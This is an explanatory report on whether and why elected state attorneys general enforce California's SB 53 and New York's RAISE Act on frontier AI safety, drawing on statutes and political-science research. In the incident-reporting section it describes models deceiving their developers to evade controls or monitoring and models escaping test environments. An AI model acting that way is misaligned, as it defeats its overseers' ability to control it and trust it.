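# How elected attorneys general decide whether to enforce frontier AI safety laws

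## The two laws and the attorney general's freedom to act

A state attorney general (AG) is the chief lawyer of a US state, who represents it in court, advises its agencies and sues companies that break its laws. In 2025 California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the models that take the most computing power to train, and made the AG responsible for seeking the main penalties. A company that hides a serious accident or ignores its published safety plan pays those penalties only if the AG decides to sue, which neither law requires. The laws' practical effect therefore depends on what motivates the AG.

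California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass later. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, compares all three.

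### What the laws require

SB 53 as enacted (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the RAISE Act as amended (New York State Senate, *A. 9449*) share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Outsiders cannot easily observe how much computing power went into a model, so an AG may need the company's records to prove that the law applies. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether anyone but the developer can verify that they are met.

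Both laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

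A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risk, which protections it applies, how it guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and how it responds to incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and must publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

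Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the California bill "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. An AG who enforces a framework is therefore enforcing commitments that the company wrote, and vague commitments are harder to enforce. New York's text is slightly more demanding. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. That wording may make it easier for New York's AG to argue that a thin framework does not comply.

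Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Models that a company uses only internally don't require a public report, but large developers send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments for these models, by default every three months.

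A separate rule bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. California's legislators added that exemption late, and it gives a company a defense even where the AG can prove that a statement was false.

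Finally, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Both laws define these as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialized;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
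- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

This is a narrow list. Under the first item, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if somebody gets hurt. According to the committee's analysis, legislators deliberately limited some categories to events that actually cause harm, in response to opponents' concerns. In November 2026, the Governor of California's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and it recommended wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If such an escape injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage, the developer's duty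 to report it probably depends on the deception item, which has two further conditions about testing and increased risk. An AG who wanted to penalize a developer for not reporting the escape would first have to show that this item covers it.

### Penalties and who can seek them

Both laws allow penalties against a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. In California the court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the AG, not district attorneys, city attorneys or private citizens, can bring the case. SB 53 also overrides any rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that cities or counties adopt on or after January 1, 2025. In New York the AG can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million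 for each later one, and the act creates no right for private parties to sue.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
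| Maximum penalty in an AG's suit | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Penalties without the AG | None for frontier developers' safety duties | $1,000 a day for registration failures |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No |

Both acts require every frontier developer to publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses cover only large developers. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue could therefore mislead the public about a dangerous model and owe no penalty under either act.

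The penalties are small for the companies the acts cover. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The total could grow if a court found many violations, but neither act explains how to count them. For example, a company that ignored one promise in its framework for six months, across three models, might have committed one violation or several.

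New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, has its own enforcement role. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts, and pay an assessment to cover its share of the program's costs. After notice and a hearing, the department's new office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or giving false information. The office can also recover unpaid assessments and write rules, including additional reporting requirements. It cannot impose the million-dollar penalties for making a false safety statement or failing to follow a framework, which require a lawsuit by the AG.

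Neither act lists an injunction among the AG's remedies. A penalty punishes past conduct, while an injunction is a court order that could require a company to publish a missing report or stop using a model until it follows its framework. California's SB 53 does let employees seek an injunction if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. Both acts also preserve remedies under other laws, so an AG who wants an injunction can look for authority in other state laws. As of November 2026, the California Governor's office had published a recommendation that the state have the power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, but this had not become law.

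Earlier drafts of both laws were harsher and gave the AG more duties. The July 2025 version of SB 53 had the AG running the incident reporting system, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September the legislature had moved that job to the Office of Emergency Services, removed the AG's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, dropped independent audits that were to begin in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also softened the RAISE Act. As introduced, it would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and send annual reports to the AG, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. The 2026 amendment reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according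 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

### How an attorney general learns of a violation

Because of those changes, incident reports now reach other agencies first. In California the developer reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be a police or public safety agency. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The AG's office is presumably one of these agencies, but no provision requires anyone to notify it. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict access to the confidential summaries about internal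 models to staff with a specific need to know.

New York's wording is slightly more favorable to its AG. The office in the Department of Financial Services "shall consider" sending incident reports and risk summaries to the AG, as appropriate, but it can still decline.

The public sees less than either agency. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist cannot use a records request to get one and ask the AG why no case followed. California's first annual summary of incidents, with names removed, is due from January 1, 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

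Employees give California's AG a more direct source of information. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee who tells the AG about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Employees can use the whistleblower hotline that the AG's office already runs, and from 2027 the AG must publish an anonymized annual summary of their reports. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. The journalist Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized these changes for limiting who qualifies. These limits matter less for employees who report a breach of law, because SB 53 leaves in place California's older protection for any employee who reports one to the government.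 An engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no rule has less protection. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York must rely on the state's general employment law.

Nobody has to check routinely whether companies comply. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this its main objection to using SB 53 as a national model. It argued that enforcement would have to rest on press reports, whistleblower tips and the AG's own suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more favorable in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe a design in which companies choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the means to verify their claims. They add that California still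 needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The statutory text supports ARI on the narrower point, since SB 53 contains no audit or inspection power. California took a step toward one in 2026 with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. But in November the governor's office was still recommending that such oversight become mandatory. For now, an AG who suspects a violation has to rely on general investigative powers. In both states, the AG can subpoena documents or testimony before filing a case, which is useful once the AG knows what to ask for.

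### Who attorneys general are, and why courts rarely make them sue

Voters elect the AG in 43 states. The governor appoints the AG in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee. Elected AGs serve four-year terms almost everywhere, but Vermont's serves two years. California and New York elect their AGs in partisan statewide elections, in the same years as their governors, most recently in November 2026. California limits its AG to two terms, and New York has no limit. In both states, the governor who signed the AI law cannot dismiss the AG at will for neglecting it. The president, by contrast, appoints the US attorney general and can remove them.

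Enforcement discretion is the attorney general's (AG's) freedom to decide whether to investigate, sue or settle, and under which law. Both AI laws preserve this discretion. Under the RAISE Act, the AG "may" bring a civil action. SB 53 makes violators subject to a penalty but does not require the AG to collect it. California's constitution makes the AG responsible for seeing that state law is adequately enforced throughout the state, but this general duty still lets the AG choose which cases to bring.

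To force an official to act, a person normally asks a court for a writ of mandamus, which California calls a writ of mandate. Courts grant it for ministerial duties, which the law requires an official to perform in a fixed way without using judgment, such as issuing a license to an applicant who has met every condition. New York's highest court explained the distinction between ministerial duties and acts that require judgment in *Klostermann v. Cuomo* (1984), and California's courts apply a similar one. Deciding whether to sue requires judgment about whether the evidence is good enough, what the case would cost, which other cases would have to wait, and how a loss would affect the AG's next case.

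The US Supreme Court gave much the same reasons in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), after death row prisoners asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used in executions. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, partly because they are badly placed to rank one possible case against all the others the agency might bring. The ruling concerns federal agencies and does not bind a state court dealing with a state official, but state judges face the same practical difficulty.

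An AG's freedom to decline to act has limits. A court might step in if an AG refused to act for a plainly illegal reason, such as a bribe, and legislators can hold hearings, change the budget or give enforcement power to somebody else. But a member of the public who thinks an AI company has broken its framework can't easily use any of these checks.

When an AG sues, the company can ask a judge to throw the case out and the AG has to defend it in public, but no one is entitled to an explanation when an AG does nothing, and there is often no record that a decision took place. This makes it hard to interpret a period without lawsuits under SB 53. Companies may have complied, the AG may never have learned of a violation, the office may be negotiating privately, or the AG may have reviewed a good case and decided not to bring it.

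### Older laws an attorney general can use instead

AGs can also choose which law to enforce, and they had broad legal tools for suing companies long before AI statutes existed. The most important of these tools is consumer protection law, a state's general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. California's version, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court can order a company to stop the practice and return money. If the AG or certain local prosecutors bring the case, the court can also impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

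The UCL supplies some of what SB 53 lacks. Its ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff sue over a breach of another statute, so an AG could argue that breaking SB 53 also violates the UCL and ask for an injunction. UCL penalties can also add up to large totals, because courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California's AG won penalties from Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation, and an appeals court upheld a total of about $302 million in 2022. The UCL also allows four years to sue, while SB 53 has no filing deadline of its own and may fall under California's general one-year limit on suits for penalties owed to the state.

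It is less clear whether a district attorney or city attorney could use the UCL in the same way. Only the AG can seek SB 53's own penalty, but the statute also preserves remedies under existing law, and a court would have to reconcile the two provisions. If local prosecutors succeeded, the AG would no longer be the only official in California able to act on a breach of SB 53.

New York's AG has comparable powers. One statute bans deceptive business practices, and an amendment signed in December 2025 extended it to unfair and abusive ones. Another, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, lets the AG seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly or persistently acts illegally. Repeated violations of the RAISE Act could plausibly qualify, though a single failure to report an incident would be harder to bring under that section.

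Consumer protection law works best when a company has told its customers something untrue, so it suits a false claim about a model's safety better than a hidden laboratory failure that misled no customer. For harm that spreads beyond customers, an AG can claim public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the public, such as health or safety. The court can order the defendant to stop the conduct and pay to repair the damage. States and cities have used the claim against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment the state's AG had won against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to the marketing and sale of a lawful product. An AI developer would very likely raise the same defense, so an AG who chose public nuisance over SB 53 would gain a stronger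 remedy but have a much less certain case.

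## Studies of how party, ambition and elections affect attorneys general

Political scientists and law professors have studied for decades how AGs use their discretion, mostly by counting the lawsuits they join and the briefs they sign. Their data come from false advertising, antitrust and disputes over federal power. The frontier AI laws are too new to have produced enough cases for statistical analysis, so applying this research to SB 53 or the RAISE Act means reasoning by analogy.

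Studies examine three political motives. Party loyalty may lead an AG to sue a president of the other party, or to treat donors to the AG's own party leniently. Ambition may lead an AG who hopes to become governor or senator to look for cases that attract attention. The election calendar may affect timing, because an AG can file before a vote to please voters or wait until afterward to avoid risk. One lawsuit can fit all three motives, as when a Democratic AG who plans to run for governor sues a famous company shortly before an election. Researchers can separate the motives only by comparing many AGs over many years.

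### Party in lawsuits against companies

AGs often pursue large companies through a multistate action, which is an investigation or set of lawsuits that several AGs run together. *The Politics of Consumer Protection* (Provost 2006) describes how these cases usually develop. One state or a small group does most of the early work, often with civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Once those states file, others file too, help with the remaining work and share the settlement money. Most defendants settle quickly and rarely admit guilt. Some ask for all or most states to join the settlement so that no other AG sues them later.

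Provost's *State Attorneys General, Entrepreneurship, and Consumer Protection in the New Federalism* (2003) examined seven high-profile multistate actions from 1996 to 1998 with a probit model, which estimates how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no choice. The ideology of a state's citizens and the structure of the AG's office best explained who joined. Provost later used every multistate consumer settlement from 1989 to 1998 to test why some states took part more often than others. States with more liberal voters took part more, and social and economic conditions also helped explain the differences.

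*An Integrated Model of U.S. State Attorney General Behavior in Multi-State Litigation* (Provost 2010) analyzed each state's decision whether to join each of 172 lawsuits that AGs filed and settled between 1989 and 2002. AGs were more likely to join when consumer interests in their state were strong, when the violation was severe and when the case promised a large settlement.

According to Lemos and Young's *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (2018), Provost found that an AG's own party had no statistically significant effect on the probability of joining a consumer protection suit, after controlling for harm to the state's citizens, their income and other factors. The number of consumer groups in the state did have an effect. So did the ideology of the state's citizens, but only when the defendant was a Fortune 500 company. The result for party means that Provost could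 not distinguish any influence from chance, which does not prove that party had none.

According to Lemos and Young, Paul Nolette, the political scientist who wrote *Federalism on Trial* (2015), also found that suits against corporations were mostly bipartisan. He counted the investigations and lawsuits that at least two AGs ran together. The number was between one and four a year throughout the 1980s, and it reached 20 in 1996, 30 in 2002 and 40 in 2008. From 2000 on, more than 40% of these multistate cases involved over half of the country's AGs.

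Money may explain part of this cooperation. In *Antitrust Law and Distributive Politics in the American States*, Provost (2014) argues that AGs from conservative states temporarily put their principles aside when a large, wealthy defendant makes a payout likely. Nolette similarly argues that when a company is already settling a consumer case with many states, an AG who stays out mainly gives up a share of the money.

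These findings suggest that Republican AGs would join a national consumer protection case against an AI company almost as readily as Democrats, at least once another state had done the work. They are a weaker guide to enforcement of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because AGs from other states can't join a claim for those laws' penalties or share what it recovers. Those AGs could still sue under their own laws. An AG who starts a suit has to pay for an investigation and risk losing, while one who joins close to settlement spends little. Provost noted in 2014 that earlier research had not separated these two groups.

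The AI laws' penalties are also small compared with a large consumer settlement. An AG who followed the pattern in Provost's data would care more about a severe violation with many victims, under a law that allows large recoveries, than about a missing safety report. If consumer groups influence enforcement because they bring complaints and publicity, AI safety groups might have a similar effect, but nobody has tested this.

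### Party in disputes with the federal government

Party matters much more when AGs fight over federal policy. Nolette found wide partisan splits in suits to make a federal agency regulate more (policy-forcing suits) and in suits to stop a federal regulation (policy-blocking suits). Democrats led the policy-forcing suits from the George W. Bush administration onward, and Republicans led the policy-blocking suits under President Obama.

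Nolette measured partisanship by counting the AGs on each side, but Lemos and Young point out that this method ignores how many AGs each party has. A brief signed by 20 Democrats and 5 Republicans looks equally partisan whether the country has 20 Democratic AGs, all of whom signed, or 45, more than half of whom did not.

Lemos and Quinn (2015), in *Litigating State Interests*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They collected 989 briefs that states filed in the US Supreme Court from its 1980 term through its 2013 term as friends of the court, meaning that they supported one side without being a party. AGs choose whether to sign such briefs, which makes the signatures useful evidence of what they care about. For each AG in each term, Lemos and Quinn compared the party of the other AGs who signed the same briefs with the party of all AGs in office:

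z = (Republican share of cosigners − Republican share of all AGs) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of cosigners, and s is the standard deviation of party among the AGs in office, which is about 0.5 when the parties are evenly balanced. If half of all AGs are Republicans but 16 of one AG's 20 cosigners are Republicans, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ √20), or about 2.7. A score above 1.96 means the cosigners were more Republican than chance would normally produce, and a score below −1.96 means they were more Democratic.

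Lemos and Quinn found that in about 94% of the cases where any state filed a brief, no state filed one for the other side. Over the whole period, the average scores of both Democratic and Republican AGs were well within the range expected by chance, and for the first 20 years the cosigners looked like a random sample of the AGs in office. After 2000, the groups of cosigners became clearly more partisan, especially among Republicans. In the 6% of cases where states opposed each other, AGs tended to divide by party, increasingly so after the mid-1990s.

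Lemos and Quinn also found that when a state's AG office changed parties, the set of AGs it signed briefs with changed little. Democratic AGs in six mostly conservative states, including Kentucky and West Virginia, increasingly signed alongside Republicans. A state's political values may therefore matter more than its AG's party label. California and New York offer no recent test of this idea because neither has elected a Republican AG since the 1990s. New York, Connecticut and Vermont were the only states where Democratic AGs came to have significantly more Democratic cosigners than chance would produce.

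AGs of both parties seemed to seek out cases in which they could support their preferred policy and their state's power at the same time. In several cases about preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, mostly Democratic groups of AGs defended state laws and no state opposed them. Defending SB 53 against the Trump administration would similarly suit a Democratic AG, who would be protecting both state authority and a law that Democrats wrote.

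The briefs in this study end in 2014, and other evidence suggests deeper divisions. Lemos and Young cite the political scientist Adam Bonica, who estimates politicians' ideology from who donates to them. By his estimates, every Democratic AG elected from 2000 to 2012 was to the left of every Republican one. In 2009 and 2010, AGs in 35 states were more extreme than the average state legislator from their own party. These estimates are based on donors, though, and an AG with partisan donors may still bring bipartisan cases.

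More recent accounts are descriptive. Miller (2025), in *State Attorneys General*, portrays AGs as highly partisan officials who regularly sue administrations of the other party, usually alongside AGs from their own. After the 2024 elections, Republicans held 28 of the 51 offices, counting the District of Columbia, and Democrats held 23. Miller concentrates on suits against the federal government, where earlier studies also found the most partisanship. *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes Democratic and Republican coalitions that both enforce the law aggressively against companies. Law firms have a reason to emphasize this threat because they sell advice about such cases, but the description fits Nolette's finding that AGs of both parties sue corporations.

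An AG can also be partisan by refusing to act. Devins and Prakash (2015), in *Fifty States, Fifty Attorneys General*, predicted that AGs would increasingly refuse to defend state laws that divide the parties. They thought this most likely where the AG belongs to a different party than the governor, the legislature or the previous AG. Democrats held all of these offices in California and New York when the two AI laws passed, so by this theory both AGs would defend them.

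It isn't clear that AI regulation divides AGs by party the way guns or abortion do. Weaver, Cease and Kromm report in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* that a bipartisan group of 36 AGs wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. Lemos and Young distinguish disputes over whether the states or the federal government should decide a question from disputes over what the national policy should be. The letter belongs to the first kind, so Republicans and Democrats could sign it without agreeing on how strictly to regulate frontier developers.

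Party loyalty should therefore lead Democratic AGs to defend the AI laws vigorously while a Republican president opposes them, and perhaps less vigorously under a Democratic president. Its effect on whether they sue a particular developer is harder to predict. A Democratic AG might be keener to sue a company that supports President Trump, but might hesitate if the company also gives money to Democrats.

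### Ambition for higher office

The office of state attorney general has a reputation as a route to the governorship. Eliot Spitzer and Andrew Cuomo both went from attorney general of New York to governor. Jerry Brown did the same in California, and Kamala Harris went from California attorney general to the US Senate and later the vice presidency.

Lists of AGs who won higher office can mislead because they leave out those who never ran or who lost. They also don't separate ambition from opportunity. For example, the University of Virginia's Center for Politics found in a tally covering 1984 to 2010 that three of Virginia's last seven governors had been AGs. But Virginia elects only three statewide executive officials and bars its governor from serving consecutive terms, so an AG there has few rivals and frequent openings.

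Provost (2010), in *When is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?*, compared AGs who ran for higher office with those who did not. Provost found that AGs begin with different levels of ambition, whereas political scientists often assume that every politician has "progressive ambition", meaning that they would accept a higher office if it came without sacrifice or risk. AGs who were active in multistate litigation were more likely to run for higher office.

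This correlation does not show whether the ambition or the lawsuits came first. Ambitious AGs may join lawsuits to get attention, but AGs who win prominent cases may also become ambitious when donors and party leaders notice them. A large legal staff could contribute to both the lawsuits and the ambition if AGs in states with large offices also have a better chance of becoming governor.

Some AGs may want to stay in the job. The Associated Press reported in *They're a path to becoming governor, but attorney general jobs are now a destination, too* (2024) that politicians now also seek the office for its own sake. California limits its AG to two terms, so an AG there who wants to remain in politics must eventually seek another office, while New York's AG has no term limit.

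An ambitious AG is likely to prefer frontier AI cases that involve well-known companies and harms that voters can easily picture. Such an AG would rather sue a developer that concealed a fatal accident than one that published a change to its framework two weeks late, even if the late publication were easy to prove. Ambition could also make SB 53 attractive to enforce. Only California's AG can enforce it and would receive all the credit for a successful case, while an AG who joins a 40-state settlement shares the credit with 39 others. But an AG who expects to run for governor may avoid a suit that would anger major employers in the state.

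### The election calendar

The studies of multistate cases concern which lawsuits AGs join, so they provide little evidence about when AGs file them. The closest evidence is about district attorneys, the local prosecutors who handle most criminal cases and are elected in most states.

In *Electoral cycles in the administration of criminal justice* (2007), Dyke examined individual criminal cases and found that prosecutors dismissed fewer of them when running for re-election. In *The effect of the election of prosecutors on criminal trials* (2014), Bandyopadhyay and McCannon tested the theory that voters judge prosecutors by the results they see in court, so a prosecutor who wants to look capable may take a case to trial that would otherwise end in a plea bargain. Data from North Carolina supported the theory. Under re-election pressure, prosecutors won more convictions at jury trials, and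 these made up a larger share of all convictions. The average punishment fell for both trials and pleas, which suggests that the mix of cases had changed.

Okafor (2021), in *Prosecutor Politics*, collected data on the careers of all district attorneys in office from roughly 1986 to 2006. In election years, more people per capita went to prison, and the total months of their sentences rose. Okafor used quasi-experimental methods, which compare similar places or periods that differ mainly in whether there is an election, making it more likely that the elections caused these increases.

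Evidence from Florida conflicts with some of these results. In *Do Prosecutor Elections Impact Prosecutor Decision Making?*, Munir (2024) studied the state's 20 judicial circuits from 2009 to 2013. Munir expected prosecutors to decline more cases in election years so they could concentrate on trials that voters would notice. But elections had no detectable effect on the share of cases that prosecutors declined or resolved through plea bargains, and jury trials became less common in election years. A five-year study of one state doesn't refute the earlier research, but the effect of elections on trials may vary by place and period.

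Criminal trials are also an imperfect guide to civil suits against companies. Police bring a district attorney a steady supply of cases, and some can go to trial before an election. An AG sues relatively few large companies and may wait years for a judgment, so voters may see the complaint before they vote but not learn whether the AG had a good case. They may also find it harder to judge whether a developer followed its safety framework than whether somebody committed a burglary. Unlike most criminal defendants, a large company can pay for a long defense and campaign publicly against the official who sued it.

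An approaching election could lead an AG to file a complaint sooner or to delay it, depending on how close the race is. Filing takes much less time than winning a case, so an AG who needs votes could file shortly before the election and leave the difficult work for later. An AG with a comfortable lead might wait, because an embarrassing early ruling could hurt the campaign. In a state where one party usually wins in November, the electoral pressure could come several months earlier, before that party's primary.

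SB 53 had been in force for only ten months when California voted in November 2026. New York's law takes effect two months after that election, and neither state has another regular AG election until November 2030. If elections encourage AGs to file cases, there should be less enforcement in 2027 and 2028 and more as 2030 approaches. Even if that happened, two AGs and one election could not rule out other causes, such as a serious accident in 2030.

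### Cases that attorneys general decline

Researchers can count the lawsuits that AGs bring, but they rarely see the cases that AGs decline. The National Association of Attorneys General maintains a public database of settlements, described in its *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*, but the database doesn't show which complaints AGs ignored or which investigations they dropped. Even open investigations are difficult to follow. When several AGs were investigating insulin prices, former Maine AG James Tierney said in the news report *Several Probes Target Insulin Drug Pricing* that it was hard to know exactly what they were looking for.

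Suppose that a Democratic attorney general receives 50 well-founded complaints about technology companies and sues five companies, while a Republican receives two and sues both. The Democrat sued in 10% of the strong cases and the Republican in all of them. A researcher who saw only the seven lawsuits would attribute the Democrat's higher count to party, when it came from having more strong cases, and would wrongly conclude that the Democrat was more willing to sue.

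Studies of multistate cases solve part of this problem. When some AGs sue a national company, the others face much the same conduct, and researchers can see which ones do not join. Provost's research is therefore more informative than a simple count of lawsuits, but it still excludes any case that no AG was willing to bring. The sample of 172 also leaves out suits that never settled, so it may overrepresent strong cases and defendants who wanted to avoid a trial.

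Controlling for the facts is hard even in cases that researchers can see. Lemos and Young caution that partisan patterns do not prove that partisanship caused AGs to act. They say almost nobody has tried to separate the possible causes, and describe Provost as the leading exception. Ideally, a researcher would compare states where a Democrat narrowly won the AG's office with similar states where a Republican narrowly won. But only 43 AGs are elected, usually every four years, so there are few close races to compare.

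SB 53 makes the problem worse because it leaves no other AGs to compare with California's. From 2027, one incident could violate both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would let researchers compare how the two states' AGs respond to the same facts. Two officials are too few for statistical analysis, but if only one sued, their internal records could show why.

A list of declined cases would help researchers, but they would also need to know why each case was declined. Munir could study Florida because the organization Measures for Justice had collected data on declined prosecutions there, which most states do not publish. Those data show what share of cases each office declined, but not whether a prosecutor lacked evidence, objected to how the police had behaved, or dropped a case the office could have won.

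From 2027, researchers will be able to compare California's annual summaries of frontier AI incidents and whistleblower reports with the number of lawsuits. To tell whether an AG declined to sue for political reasons or because the case was weak, they would also need to know which incident reports reached the AG and how strong the evidence was.

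## How long earlier technology laws went without public enforcement

State legislatures relied on AGs to enforce technology laws long before SB 53, and some of those laws went years without a public case. The four below give a rough idea of how long an AG can leave such a law unused. This small, hand-picked sample can't show how common long gaps in enforcement are, and it probably overrepresents slow starts, because an old law that nobody has used attracts comment.

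Texas's biometric law requires a business to inform people and get their consent before it captures their fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the AG can seek the penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Washington State has a similar law, which only its AG can enforce, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017). Under California's bot disclosure law, operators of automated social media accounts must disclose that the accounts are bots when using them to influence a sale or an election. Vermont's law requires data brokers to register with the state every year and meet minimum security standards. Data brokers are companies that sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with.

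| Law | In force | First public action by the AG | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas biometric law | September 1, 2001 | February 14, 2022 (suit against Meta) | 20 years, 5 months |
| Washington biometric law | July 23, 2017 | None known | 9 years, 4 months as of December 2026 |
| Vermont data broker law | January 1, 2019 | March 10, 2020 (suit against Clearview AI) | 1 year, 2 months |
| California bot disclosure law | July 1, 2019 | None known | 7 years, 5 months as of December 2026 |

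The Texas law dates to September 2001, when the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to collection and use of biometric identifiers* took effect with both the consent rule and the $25,000 penalty. News reports often date the law to 2009 instead, which would make the gap before public enforcement just under 13 years. Legislators moved the law to a different part of the state's code, effective April 1, 2009, and amended it that September, according to the history printed with the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier*.

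The two entries marked "none known" are less certain than the dates, because a small settlement is easy to miss. WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026), which summarizes the AG's August 2026 report, mentions no case under the biometric law. California's bot law is harder to check because it sets no penalties, as ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019) noted before the law took effect. According to Perkins Coie, the AG can enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), so a settlement over bots might appear in the records only as a UCL case. A bill, *California AB 410* (2025), proposed letting the AG and local prosecutors sue directly under the bot law.

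Vermont's AG acted much sooner than the others, but with little success. According to LexBlog, Clearview AI, which sells a facial recognition service, registered as a data broker in January 2020, shortly before The New York Times published an article about the company. The Vermont Attorney General's Office (2020) announced that the state sent Clearview a cease-and-desist letter on March 5 and sued five days later. CDIA, a trade association for companies that handle consumer data, called the suit the first enforcement action under the law. The suit alleged that Clearview had acquired data fraudulently by copying photographs from websites, not that it had failed to register.

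A court dismissed that suit because the state had filed it in the wrong county. The AG filed again in April 2025, this time only under Vermont's consumer protection law (Vermont Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI*, 2025). A judge dismissed the new suit too, finding that Clearview had too few contacts with Vermont for its courts to hear the case (Kriger, *Testimony on H.211 before House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development*, 2026). A short gap in the table can therefore be followed by years of litigation that produce no penalty.

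### What ended the silence in Texas

For part of the 20 years, there may have been few obvious companies to sue. Facebook, now owned by Meta, was founded in 2004 and introduced software for recognizing faces in users' photographs later. But the state's complaint alleged that Facebook, one of the world's best-known companies, had been violating Texans' privacy for over a decade, and the law went unused during that time.

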